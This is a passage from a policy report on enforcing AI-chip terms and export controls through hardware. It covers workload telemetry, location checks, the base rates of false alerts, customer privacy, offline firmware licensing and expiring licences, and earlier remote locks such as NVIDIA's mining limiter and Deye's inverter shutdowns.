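Some terms depend on what a chip is doing, such as the hypothetical safety term requiring customers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The amount of computing is the easiest thing to measure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could count its clock cycles, or some other sign of activity, and sign the total with its private key.

A count can clear a customer without revealing what they were doing. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the 1,000 chips in Johor would need almost eight years to reach the threshold, so NVIDIA could rule out a reportable run there as long as it knew that no other chips were involved.

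For larger clusters, NVIDIA would have to tell training from other work. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then exchange their results before starting the next step. The same cycle repeats for weeks. This leaves patterns in the telemetry, but other work can leave similar ones:

| Measurement | What large-scale training tends to look like | What else can look similar |
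|---|---|---|
| Power and utilisation | Close to the maximum for weeks, across many chips at once | A long scientific simulation |
| Memory traffic | Heavy and regular, as chips read and update the model | Running a finished model for users |
| Traffic between chips | Frequent bursts as chips exchange results | A simulation, or a finished model spread over several chips |
| Traffic to the host computer | Large bursts at intervals, when the software saves a copy of the model | Loading data or making ordinary backups |

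Combining the measurements should work better than using any one alone. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that large training runs have a recognisable combination of chip count, steady high utilisation and communication patterns. An engineer could write rules to recognise this combination, or train a machine-learning classifier on data from known workloads.

However, O'Gara and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and they list the best choice of measurements as an open research question. They also expect some customers to disguise their work. A customer could add pointless calculations to break up the pattern, or divide a training run between several data centres so that each part looked small. Either method would cost money or slow the training, but a company with a strong reason to hide its work might accept that.

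Even a perfect training detector would not settle whether someone had broken NVIDIA's data-centre rule, which covers film rendering as well as AI training.

NVIDIA would also need to know which chips were working together. A server's processor can detect the devices inside its own machine, and network cards and switches can detect the devices plugged directly into them, but none of these can detect the whole cluster. Cluster management software can, and NVIDIA already makes some. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that this software would be secure enough to rely on, because the operator could tamper with it and because data centres mix equipment from different suppliers.

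The proposed encrypted links could help detect a breach, because each chip would have to identify itself before it could join a cluster. The H100 already has hardware that encrypts its traffic with the host computer. Encrypting the faster direct links between H100s would probably need additional hardware.

Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. That makes it harder to say where a cluster ends, and NVIDIA might have to combine records from different companies in different countries to detect a single training run.

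### Location does not identify the user

Suppose all 1,000 chips in Johor pass attestation and reply to Singapore within 10 milliseconds. The neocloud could still be renting 600 of them to a company in Shenzhen, which would send its data and receive the results over the internet. No chip would have moved, and every location check would be correct. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes this point about the new requirement for neoclouds, noting that a company can use computing power abroad without importing any components.

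Attestation does not help because it identifies the chip, not the customer. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence record has fields for a server's name, addresses, hardware and software, but none for the person renting it or the job it is running. Cloud tenants may sign up for the service themselves, and the release notes describe separate alert settings for cloud providers and their tenants. NVIDIA may therefore know who some tenants are, but a tenant with something to hide would have little reason to register.

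The neocloud's billing records are much better evidence, but NVIDIA would have to ask the neocloud for them. Even these records might list only a shell company, or a reseller that had rented the same chips to someone else. To enforce a term about who uses its products, a chip maker would need to check the neocloud's customers as well as the chips.

### Why most alerts could be false

Diverted chips are rare, so even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose NVIDIA checks 100,000 chips, of which 50 have gone to a forbidden destination. The test catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These figures are invented, except the fleet size, which is close to the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers.

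The test flags 95% of the 50 diverted chips, or about 48. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,950 chips that were not diverted, or about 500. NVIDIA therefore gets about 548 alerts, and only about 9% of them are correct. If NVIDIA stopped every flagged chip, it would stop about ten legitimate chips for each diverted one.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which improvements would help:

| Assumption | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
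|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 48 | 500 | 9% |
| Test catches 99% of diverted chips | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Test wrongly flags 0.05% of honest chips | 48 | 50 | 49% |
| 500 chips diverted instead of 50 | 475 | 498 | 49% |
| Second, independent test on every flagged chip | 45 | 2 | 95% |

Catching more of the diverted chips makes an alarm almost no more reliable, because false alarms come from chips that were not diverted. Adding a second test helps most, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Repeating the delay measurement an hour later would not count as a second test if the same congested line slowed both replies. Comparing the delay with shipping records, or sending someone to look for the chip, would be much more independent. According to TechRadar, NVIDIA plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

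Frequent testing would also produce many false alarms. If NVIDIA ran the test every day, and each day's errors were independent, about 84% of compliant chips would set off at least one false alarm within a year. NVIDIA would have to wait for repeated failures before acting. But the errors would probably cluster, because a fault in one data centre's connection could make every chip there look distant at once.

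Opt-in monitoring could lower the share of correct alerts further. A smuggler is unlikely to enrol a diverted chip in a service that reports its location, so diverted chips would be rarer among enrolled chips than in the market as a whole. If only five of the 100,000 enrolled chips were diverted, about 1% of alerts would be correct.

An alert could justify asking a customer for an explanation, but not switching off a chip automatically.

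### Customer privacy and trade secrets

The data that could reveal a breach can also reveal how a customer's business is doing. If utilisation at the neocloud in Johor fell from 90% to 50%, anyone who saw the figures would know it was losing customers. NVIDIA would have an interest in that information, since it sells chips to the neocloud's rivals and runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud.

AI developers have different secrets to protect. The communication patterns that help a classifier recognise training also depend on how the developer has divided the model between chips. An expert with detailed records of these patterns might be able to work out part of the developer's method, when a large run started and how long it took. If the developer is renting the chips, the operator decides whether to install the agent.

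The Fleet Intelligence agent's code is public, so customers can check what it sends, but they cannot check what NVIDIA does with the data afterwards in the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. NVIDIA also plans to collect anonymous fault data from all installations to help predict failures. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, although its cloud service processes the data.

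Governments have similar worries. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which NVIDIA denied. Delay-based location does not require access to the data on a chip, but that may not reassure a customer who already distrusts NVIDIA. O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that whoever receives the information could use it for surveillance or to obstruct lawful business.

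NVIDIA could reduce these risks by collecting less data. To check the rule on 10^26 operations, it could collect a signed monthly total from each cluster instead of a record of every second. To check an export condition, it could ask only whether a chip was in a permitted country. But a monthly total would not help much to distinguish training from a scientific simulation, and a customer who received a false alert might have to hand over the detailed records anyway to show that it had complied.

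Trusted execution environments could help with other rules. For example, a developer could use one to show NVIDIA that it had run a required safety test, without handing over the model. O'Gara and colleagues consider this promising, but how to do it across the thousands of chips in a large training run is still an open question.

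## Restricting a chip after a breach

Suppose NVIDIA investigates an alert about the neocloud in Johor and establishes that 200 of its 1,000 chips are now in Shenzhen. Its possible responses range from a letter to the destruction of the chips. In order of severity, they are:

| Response | What it needs technically | How fast it acts | Can the chip maker undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing on the chip | Within a day, but the chips keep running | Yes |
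| Refusal of future sales | Customer records, and resellers who check them | At the customer's next order | Yes |
| Loss of support and updates | Control over who can download new versions | Over months, as faults go unfixed | Yes, though not the harm done in the meantime |
| Loss of paid software features | Software that checks for a licence | Minutes to days | Yes, by issuing a licence |
| Reduced speed | A limit in the driver, firmware or circuits | When a licence expires | Yes, though not the lost working time |
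| Refusal to start | A check in the firmware before the chip does any work | At the next restart | Yes, if a new licence can reach the chip |
| Permanent disablement | Fuses on the chip, or a way to erase the code it starts from | At once | No, except perhaps by a factory repair |

A warning would go to the neocloud, and whoever runs the chips in Shenzhen might never see it. A warning is still a sensible first step, because most alerts could be false and an honest customer may be able to disprove one with shipping records. Refusing future sales puts more pressure on a customer that wants to grow, but that customer could try to buy through a reseller or a new shell company.

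Withholding updates can hurt tenants who had no part in the breach, because those renting the neocloud's remaining 800 chips would have their data on machines with unrepaired security flaws. Withholding them also undermines the stronger responses, because a chip maker needs firmware updates to deliver a licence check or to fix a flaw in one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making updates compulsory instead. Its design, called FlexHEG, seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can block the chip's work. The second processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. Whoever controlled the updates could shorten or lengthen that interval.

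Slowing a chip can be almost as severe as stopping it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the research organisation RAND has described a scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A job that normally takes 11.6 days would then take more than three years. But the owner could still copy data off the machine and save unfinished work, which would matter a great deal to a customer the chip maker had wrongly accused.

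A check that runs only when the chip starts has no effect until the next restart, and an owner who knew about the check could leave the chip running for months. A chip maker that wanted a more predictable effect would have to repeat the check while the chip was running.

Permanently disabling a chip adds little to letting its licence expire, since the chip is useless either way. It mainly removes the chance to correct a mistake. In the earlier example of 100,000 monitored chips, if the chip maker destroyed every flagged chip, about 500 of them would belong to honest customers. Those chips would be worth $10 million at the hypothetical price of $20,000 each.

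FlexHEG includes an option to destroy a chip by blowing many microscopic fuses, but only when sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. It protects against tampering by the owner, and a chip maker could not use it to punish a breach of contract.

### Stop messages and expiring licences

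A shutdown command, the obvious way to stop a chip remotely, has to travel through equipment that the owner controls. The operator in Shenzhen could disconnect the chips from the internet or, if tenants needed the connection, block only the traffic from NVIDIA. The chips would then keep working because the command would never reach them.

An operating licence that expires avoids this problem, because an owner who blocked NVIDIA's traffic would also block the renewal. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device.

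The owner can still attack the licence, but that is harder than blocking a message. They would have to forge a signature, reuse an old licence or stop the chip from checking it. The chip also needs its own way of measuring when the licence runs out, because the owner could set back the host computer's clock.

A location check can work in the same way. In one version of FlexHEG, a chip regularly contacts a trusted landmark server and enters a restricted mode if it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted place. Whoever runs the landmarks could therefore shut down a particular chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the chips' messages anonymous, so that a landmark's operator could not tell which ones to ignore, and letting chips rely on landmarks run by several countries.

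An expiring licence burdens every customer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. They all have to renew, and if the renewal system fails, their chips stop. A stop message affects only the customers the chip maker has decided to stop.

FlexHEG could limit this burden by requiring a licence only for certain work, such as very large training runs. A chip without a licence could also fall back to a baseline set of permitted uses, such as work in small clusters. This would suit the hypothetical safety term on training runs above 10^26 operations, because a film studio or a university would never need the licence. An export ban is meant to make the chip useless to whoever has it, so allowing some uses would undermine the ban.

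### Offline licensing step by step

James Petrie gives a detailed design for such a licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. He calls it offline licensing because the chip does not need an internet connection. The owner can fetch a licence on another computer and carry it to the machine. The design works as follows:

1. **Request.** The owner reads the chip's unique device number and sends it to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator can also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
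2. **Signed licence.** If the regulator approves, it creates a small file containing the device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
3. **Verification.** After the chip has checked its own firmware, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the device number is its own, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
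4. **Recording.** The chip stores the licence number permanently, so the owner cannot use the same licence again. It then adds the allowance to a counter.
5. **Counting down.** The chip works normally while the counter falls with each clock cycle.
6. **Expiry.** When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it returns an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

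The rule about licence numbers means that the chip has to remember only the highest number so far, and that the owner must use licences in order. Someone who loaded number 8 before number 7 could no longer use number 7.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure time. The chip does not have to detect whether it is training a model or rendering a film, so he expects the change to be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. Without access to the chips' unpublished designs, he roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

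The design depends on the three features described earlier: firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that survives a loss of power. It also needs a device number that is very hard to change, since otherwise one licence could serve thousands of chips. Petrie lists some further features as useful but less important:

- Attestation that covers the minimum firmware version and the licences used, so that the regulator can check both.
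- A second way of measuring use, so that the chip can compare two readings and detect tampering with one of them.
- Packaging that shows signs of tampering during an inspection, or that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it.

Petrie concedes that an attacker with the right equipment could interfere with the wires that carry the count, or find a way to use the chip that avoids the check. He says the part that halts the chip could also be vulnerable, and leaves its defence to whoever builds it. He argues that such attacks may be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles would matter less to a buyer who needed only 200 chips.

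Software flaws could spread much more easily. If the chip maker released one flawed firmware version, an owner who did not update past it could exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before each release, including by independent researchers, because the chip maker has an interest in keeping costs down and avoiding disruption to customers.

Owners could also stockpile licences. A chip with a year's supply in storage would keep working for a year after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie proposes making owners prove, by attestation, that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

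Customers who already have chips would have to install the new firmware, and the new restriction gives them a reason not to. Petrie suggests that a government could require the update or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and that the warranty could also depend on it. These measures might persuade the neocloud in Johor, but they would give little incentive to a buyer in Shenzhen who has no warranty and cannot expect to buy from NVIDIA directly. Offline licensing would therefore have to be on the chips before they were smuggled.

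### If the chip maker holds the key

Petrie's design gives the signing key to a regulator. He says chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence because they have a conflict of interest. For example, a company might approve a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity. The chip maker can still deliver licences from its own servers, but it cannot create them.

If NVIDIA held the key to enforce its own terms, the conflict could be reversed, because NVIDIA might gain from refusing a licence to a customer who would then have to buy a more expensive chip. It would also base its refusal on a contract it wrote and evidence it collected, whereas a regulator would normally need legal authority for the rule it was applying.

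If a company signed licences with a single key, a thief who stole that key could issue licences too. To prevent this, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest requiring signatures from all or most of a group of governments. A company could instead give a second key to an outside body.

Even in the original design, the separation between regulator and chip maker is weaker than it looks, because the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the chip maker signs. NVIDIA could therefore release a version with a different public key, and any chip that installed it would accept licences from somebody else. The regulator would have to inspect each release to rule this out.

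A chip maker with the key would also receive the information in the licence requests, including where customers' chips are and what they are for. If the company closed down or stopped supporting an old product, its customers' chips would stop working unless it first released firmware without the check.

### How long a licence should last

A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. If the chip maker refuses to renew the licence, the chip stops within that time.

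This example limits the number of operations, which can easily be compared with the size of a training run, but this makes the expiry date less predictable. A chip working at half speed would take 23 days to use up the licence, and an idle chip would never use it up. Counting clock cycles instead avoids most of this problem, because the clock normally keeps ticking even when the chip is idle. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

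Short licences let a chip maker act quickly, but they also put customers at risk of losing the use of their chips if its licence server breaks down. The chip receives no new licence whether the chip maker refuses a renewal or the server fails. So if the chip maker wants every honest customer's chips to keep working through a ten-day outage, it must accept that a smuggler's chips could also keep working for at least ten days after it refuses to renew their licences.

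Suppose each chip always stores one spare licence. At any moment it has the spare and whatever remains of the current one. It can therefore survive an outage at least as long as one licence, while a chip whose renewals have been refused can run for up to two licences:

| Size of licence, in operations | One licence lasts | Outage that every chip survives | Longest a refused chip keeps running | How long 100 licences last |
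|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10^20 | 1.2 days | 1.2 days | 2.3 days | 116 days |
| 10^21 | 11.6 days | 11.6 days | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^22 | 116 days | 116 days | 231 days | 32 years |

All these figures assume that the chip runs constantly at full speed.

The last column matters because an existing chip may be able to record only a limited number of licences. The most secure place to record them is a set of tiny fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses, but the number on the H100 is not public. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 unused fuses would run out in under four months with licences of 10^20 operations each. A chip maker would need licences of about 10^21 operations to cover even a few years, so it could not stop a chip within hours.

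Restarts make the shortage worse. In the basic design, the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. An operator who restarted a chip every week would use at least one licence a week, so 100 fuses would last less than two years no matter how large each licence was. To preserve the balance, the chip would need secure memory that it can rewrite but the owner cannot.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. Each time such a chip started, it would create a request containing a random number. The regulator would sign a reply that worked only for that request, so the owner could not reuse an old one. But a chip that restarted during a server outage would not work until the server came back, so honest customers would depend on the server even more.

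Renewals could also fail one at a time. With licences of 11.6 days, the 1,000 chips in Johor would need about 31,500 renewals a year. If one in 10,000 failed and nobody noticed before the spare ran out, about three chips a year would stop. Training uses many chips in step, so one stopped chip could hold up a job running on all 1,000.

A chip maker could reduce these risks by running several independent servers and warning customers well before a licence ran out. It could also slow the chip for a while before stopping it. That would help honest customers during an outage, but it would also let a smuggler keep using the chip at reduced speed for that time.

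### Licences already on sale

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, described earlier, restricts an unlicensed virtual machine after 20 minutes and more severely after 24 hours. Both deadlines are the same in a newer edition of NVIDIA's licensing guide. The product is still current. NVIDIA last updated its documentation, which includes a client licensing guide, on 5 November 2026.

The licence can also set how much of a function a customer can use. According to NVIDIA's guide for version 16, one of its licences allows a single display of 1280 × 1024 pixels on recent GPUs used directly under Windows. The workstation licence allows up to four displays at much higher resolutions. A chip maker could use the same method to restrict one function after a breach without affecting the others.

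The system is a much weaker way to control a chip than offline licensing. Its licences come from a pool that virtual machines share, so they are not tied to a particular GPU. The countdown begins when the virtual machine starts and loads its driver, which suggests that restarting the machine would give the user another 20 minutes at full speed. Restarting that often would be a nuisance for an office worker and close to useless for a long computation. A company training AI directly on the chips in Shenzhen, without virtual machines, would generally not need this licence, so NVIDIA could not stop the work by withholding it.

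NVIDIA has also had to decide how long a licence should last. A virtual machine that shuts down properly returns its licence to the pool, but if it crashes, the licence can stay unavailable for seven days. NVIDIA (2025) warns that customers who create and delete many machines can run out of licences this way, and advises them to shorten the borrowing period. Until they do, new machines could slow down even if the customer has paid for enough licences. The known issues in the current documentation include other innocent causes, such as a licence request that fails because of a proxy server or a driver upgrade.

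Customers can run the licence server themselves, which gives them some control over its reliability. This works for collecting software fees, but it would be less suitable for enforcing an export condition, because the customer might be the one breaking the rule.

Intel tried to sell access to circuits already in its processors. Under Intel On Demand, customers could buy fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with some functions switched off, then pay to activate those functions. According to TechSpot, they included accelerators for moving data and for analysing it in memory, and a security feature called Software Guard Extensions.

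Intel appears to have abandoned the scheme. It archived the public code repository on 10 November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, citing the website Phoronix, says Intel quietly discontinued the scheme. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have it. Intel made no formal announcement, but TechRadar reports that it removed most of the support pages and that cloud companies had refused to pay for functions already built into the processors they bought.

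Intel's On Demand shows that a chip maker can ship a processor with locked functions and unlock them later by licence. It is weaker evidence for enforcement after a breach, because Intel was selling extra functions, and customers who paid nothing kept everything that came with the processor. Buyers disliked even this arrangement, and would probably object more strongly to a licence that could take away performance they had already paid for. The chip maker might need to offer something in return, such as a lower price or permission to buy a chip that export rules would otherwise deny them.

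### What needs new hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering, while "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms have no clear route to being built. The ratings most relevant to restricting a chip are:

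| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer's account | Currently deployable |
| A chip checks for a signed licence, using security features already on sale | Near-term |
| The same check, secure against a determined attacker who has the chip | Requires R&D |
| An off-switch built into the chip's circuits | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of a chip | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
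| A limit inside the chip on connecting it to others | Speculative |

Suspending an account is the only restriction in the table that a company could use now. It would not affect the chips in Shenzhen, but it would work well if the neocloud still had all its chips and one tenant was misusing them. The neocloud could cut off that tenant within minutes without interrupting the others. NVIDIA could do the same to customers of its own cloud service, but for other clouds it would have to persuade the operator.

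The taxonomy is more cautious than Petrie, who thought a firmware licence could be ready within a year, partly because it covers international treaties, where a government might attack its own chips in a specialised laboratory. It also says that ordinary companies would mostly try to alter firmware or exploit mistakes in the licence check, which existing security techniques can in principle deal with. The near-term rating is therefore probably more relevant to a chip maker enforcing its terms against commercial customers, though a smuggling network with expert help would be harder to stop.

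The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and he notes that companies may have made more progress in private. Some of the published work is also out of date. The taxonomy repeats RAND's comparison of its own 1% scheme with Intel On Demand and calls On Demand commercially viable, although Intel had archived the On Demand code five months earlier.

The taxonomy also considers voluntary action by industry and concludes that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are "effectively unavailable" there. But its scenario concerns AI developers and cloud companies, which mostly have to take the chips they can buy. NVIDIA designs its own chips, so it could add a lock without anyone's agreement. The obstacles would be cost, customers' reactions, and NVIDIA's public rejection of kill switches.

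A lock built into the circuits would be harder to remove than one in firmware. The taxonomy describes another design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry, and the chip stops working properly if any block isn't regularly authorised, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the lock would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. According to the taxonomy, 40,000 is probably not enough once each block also has to resist attacks that measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

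Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a chip. The taxonomy cites an estimate of another four years before such chips are in wide use, on top of the 18 months to four years of development mentioned earlier. A chip maker that began now would therefore keep selling chips without the lock for several more years.

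## How earlier remote locks worked out

Chips with built-in off-switches are still years away, but hardware makers have already used simpler locks to control what customers do with products they own. NVIDIA has twice used its GeForce driver to restrict how people use its gaming cards. Deye, a Chinese maker of solar inverters, built an authorisation check into its products, and in November 2024 some of them stopped working in American homes.

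### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers were competing with cryptocurrency miners for graphics cards. Ethereum was the most popular currency to mine on these cards. To mine it, a computer repeated a calculation called hashing as fast as it could to try to earn new coins. The number of attempts per second is called the hash rate. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) estimated that an RTX 3060, then a new GeForce card, could make around $5 a day in profit at its full hash rate.

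NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021, would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the card's hash rate by about 50%. The same announcement launched the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate product for miners with no display outputs. The hash-rate limit therefore also helped NVIDIA segment the market, because it gave miners a reason to buy the CMP.

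NVIDIA's mining limiter worked much as remote enforcement would, because the driver had to detect what the owner was doing and slow the card in response. But it was not a penalty for breaking NVIDIA's terms. NVIDIA cited no rule against mining when it announced the limiter, and an older GeForce licence had allowed blockchain processing in data centres.

According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for GeForce, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the mining limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* said that Ethereum mining was easy to detect, but warned that locks of this kind had rarely lasted, since a single failure could unlock every RTX 3060.

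NVIDIA itself caused the first failure. By 16 March, 19 days after the card went on sale, it had released a test driver that lacked part of the limiter. NVIDIA said it had included internal development code by accident, and it withdrew the driver. But Smith pointed out that the driver carried NVIDIA's genuine signature, so the cards would accept it, and that it had no expiry date. Anyone with a copy could use it indefinitely and pass it on. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux.

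NVIDIA reinstated the limiter in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. It then extended the limit to other cards, The Block reported on 18 May 2021 in *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners*. NVIDIA's Matt Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change covered newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would start shipping in late May. Boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", and customers' existing cards would keep their full speed.

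According to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, over 80% of the GeForce cards of that generation that the company shipped in the quarter ending 1 August 2021 had the limiter. NVIDIA did not say how many cards that was.

NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, weakened the limiter in stages. In August 2021 it announced that it could restore 70% of a limited card's mining performance, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. On 7 May 2022 it said it could restore full speed on some cards, The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported. TechPowerUp listed only two models as exceptions and said a separate team had verified the claim. Those two models had a newer version of the limiter, which NVIDIA had introduced that year. NiceHash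 soon restored 90% of their speed as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The limiter could still have deterred miners after NiceHash partly defeated it. Suppose a miner pays $600 for a card that would earn $5 a day at full speed, and that earnings fall in proportion to the hash rate. Without a limiter, the miner recovers the price in 120 days. If the limiter halves the earnings for 80 days and new software then restores the card to 70% of full speed, the miner needs 194 days. A miner who worried that the price of Ethereum might fall before then could decide not to buy the card.

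It is hard to tell how many miners switched from GeForce cards to NVIDIA's mining chips. NVIDIA earned $266 million from mining chips in the quarter to 1 August 2021 and $3.06 billion from gaming products, but the gaming figure includes any GeForce cards that miners bought. Graphics card prices were falling steadily by early 2022, according to The Block, but NiceHash had already weakened the mining limiter by then, so other causes may have mattered more. Shilov, in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that the limiter had somewhat reduced the cards' appeal to miners.

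In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for an attack on NVIDIA and reportedly demanded that the company remove the limiter. According to PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*, the group then threatened to leak files about NVIDIA's GPUs unless the company published the source code of its drivers. A chip maker that could stop data-centre chips would be a more attractive target, because anyone who stole its signing key might be able to hold its customers to ransom.

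NVIDIA appears to have withdrawn the limiter in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti had installed the latest driver and found that the card mined at twice its usual speed. NVIDIA had not mentioned the change in its release notes. Ethereum no longer used mining by then, so Shilov thought the withdrawal made sense, while TechPowerUp suggested that NVIDIA wanted to clear unsold stock. Both articles relied on the same owner's tests, not an announcement by NVIDIA.

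### The GeForce driver and virtual machines

NVIDIA's other lock on gaming cards blocked their use in Windows virtual machines. A computer's owner can give a virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU, which is called GPU passthrough. Until March 2021, the GeForce driver would not run if it detected that it was inside a Windows virtual machine, and Windows displayed an error called Code 43. The same card worked normally outside the virtual machine.

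The refusal seems to have begun in 2014. In *nvidia gpu passthrough and code 43 errors*, the forum user jude (2015) quoted an August 2014 blog that traced it to a particular driver version. According to the blog, NVIDIA called the refusal an unintentional bug but did not plan to fix it. This is thin evidence of what NVIDIA said, since jude was quoting someone else's account.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* says instead that NVIDIA created the error deliberately, to keep GeForce cards separate from its more expensive products. The error did not appear on Quadro and Tesla cards, which NVIDIA sold to businesses. Even if the error began as a bug, NVIDIA left it in place for almost seven years, which had much the same effect as a rule.

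The lock was a rough substitute for NVIDIA's ban on using the gaming driver in data centres. A driver cannot detect whether it is in a data centre, but it can often detect a virtual machine, which cloud companies commonly use to rent out computing power. However, the lock would not have affected a warehouse of gaming cards that ran without virtual machines. It did affect people at home who used Linux and wanted to play Windows games, and developers who wanted to test a game on both systems with one computer.

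NVIDIA itself named those two groups when it lifted the restriction, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*. The change came with a driver that NVIDIA released on 30 March 2021 and applied to GeForce cards going back several generations. StorageReview noted that the chips had always been capable of passthrough.

The blog that described the refusal in August 2014 also gave a workaround, so the lock stopped determined users for a few months at most. NVIDIA kept the lock for years afterwards, perhaps because the people who defeated it were mostly hobbyists with one or two cards. A company that wanted to run hundreds of cards had more reason to pay for a product that NVIDIA supported.

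NVIDIA now let a GeForce card serve one virtual machine, but a customer who wanted to share a card between several still needed an enterprise GPU. Offices with many virtual desktops need to share cards, and NVIDIA sells licences for this, so the company gave up the part of the lock that probably earned it least. According to StorageReview, someone had already defeated the restriction on sharing by 2021, at least on some cards.

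### Deye's solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that household appliances use, so the panels can't power the house if it stops. heise online's *Photovoltaics* reports that in November 2024, inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message telling owners to contact the dealer.

Deye told heise online that its contracts barred distributors from selling inverters in the United States if the models lacked certification from UL, a product-safety organisation, and local electricity companies had not listed them. Deye's inverters regularly check whether they are authorised. If the check fails, a message appears, which Deye said happened without human involvement.

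Deye and press reports differ on how serious the restriction was. Deye said that "a few inverters have displayed a pop-up message", all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. But heise online reported that inverters had stopped working. In a statement on 19 November, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which develop competing inverters, also referred to reports that homeowners' inverters had stopped. There is no independent count of the affected inverters. The BornCity blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* suggests that the problem reached other countries, which Deye denied.

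BornCity also reported that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. If so, the check depended on information from outside the house. Deye could then truthfully say that no employee had sent a command, but the shutdown would still count as remote enforcement because the company had programmed the inverters to stop.

The companies also disagreed about the reason for the lock. Deye said it was for safety, because inverters that did not meet the requirements could be dangerous. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek said the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements, which would suggest Deye was protecting a sales territory. EG4 and Luxpowertek had an interest in making a rival look bad, but both explanations could be true.

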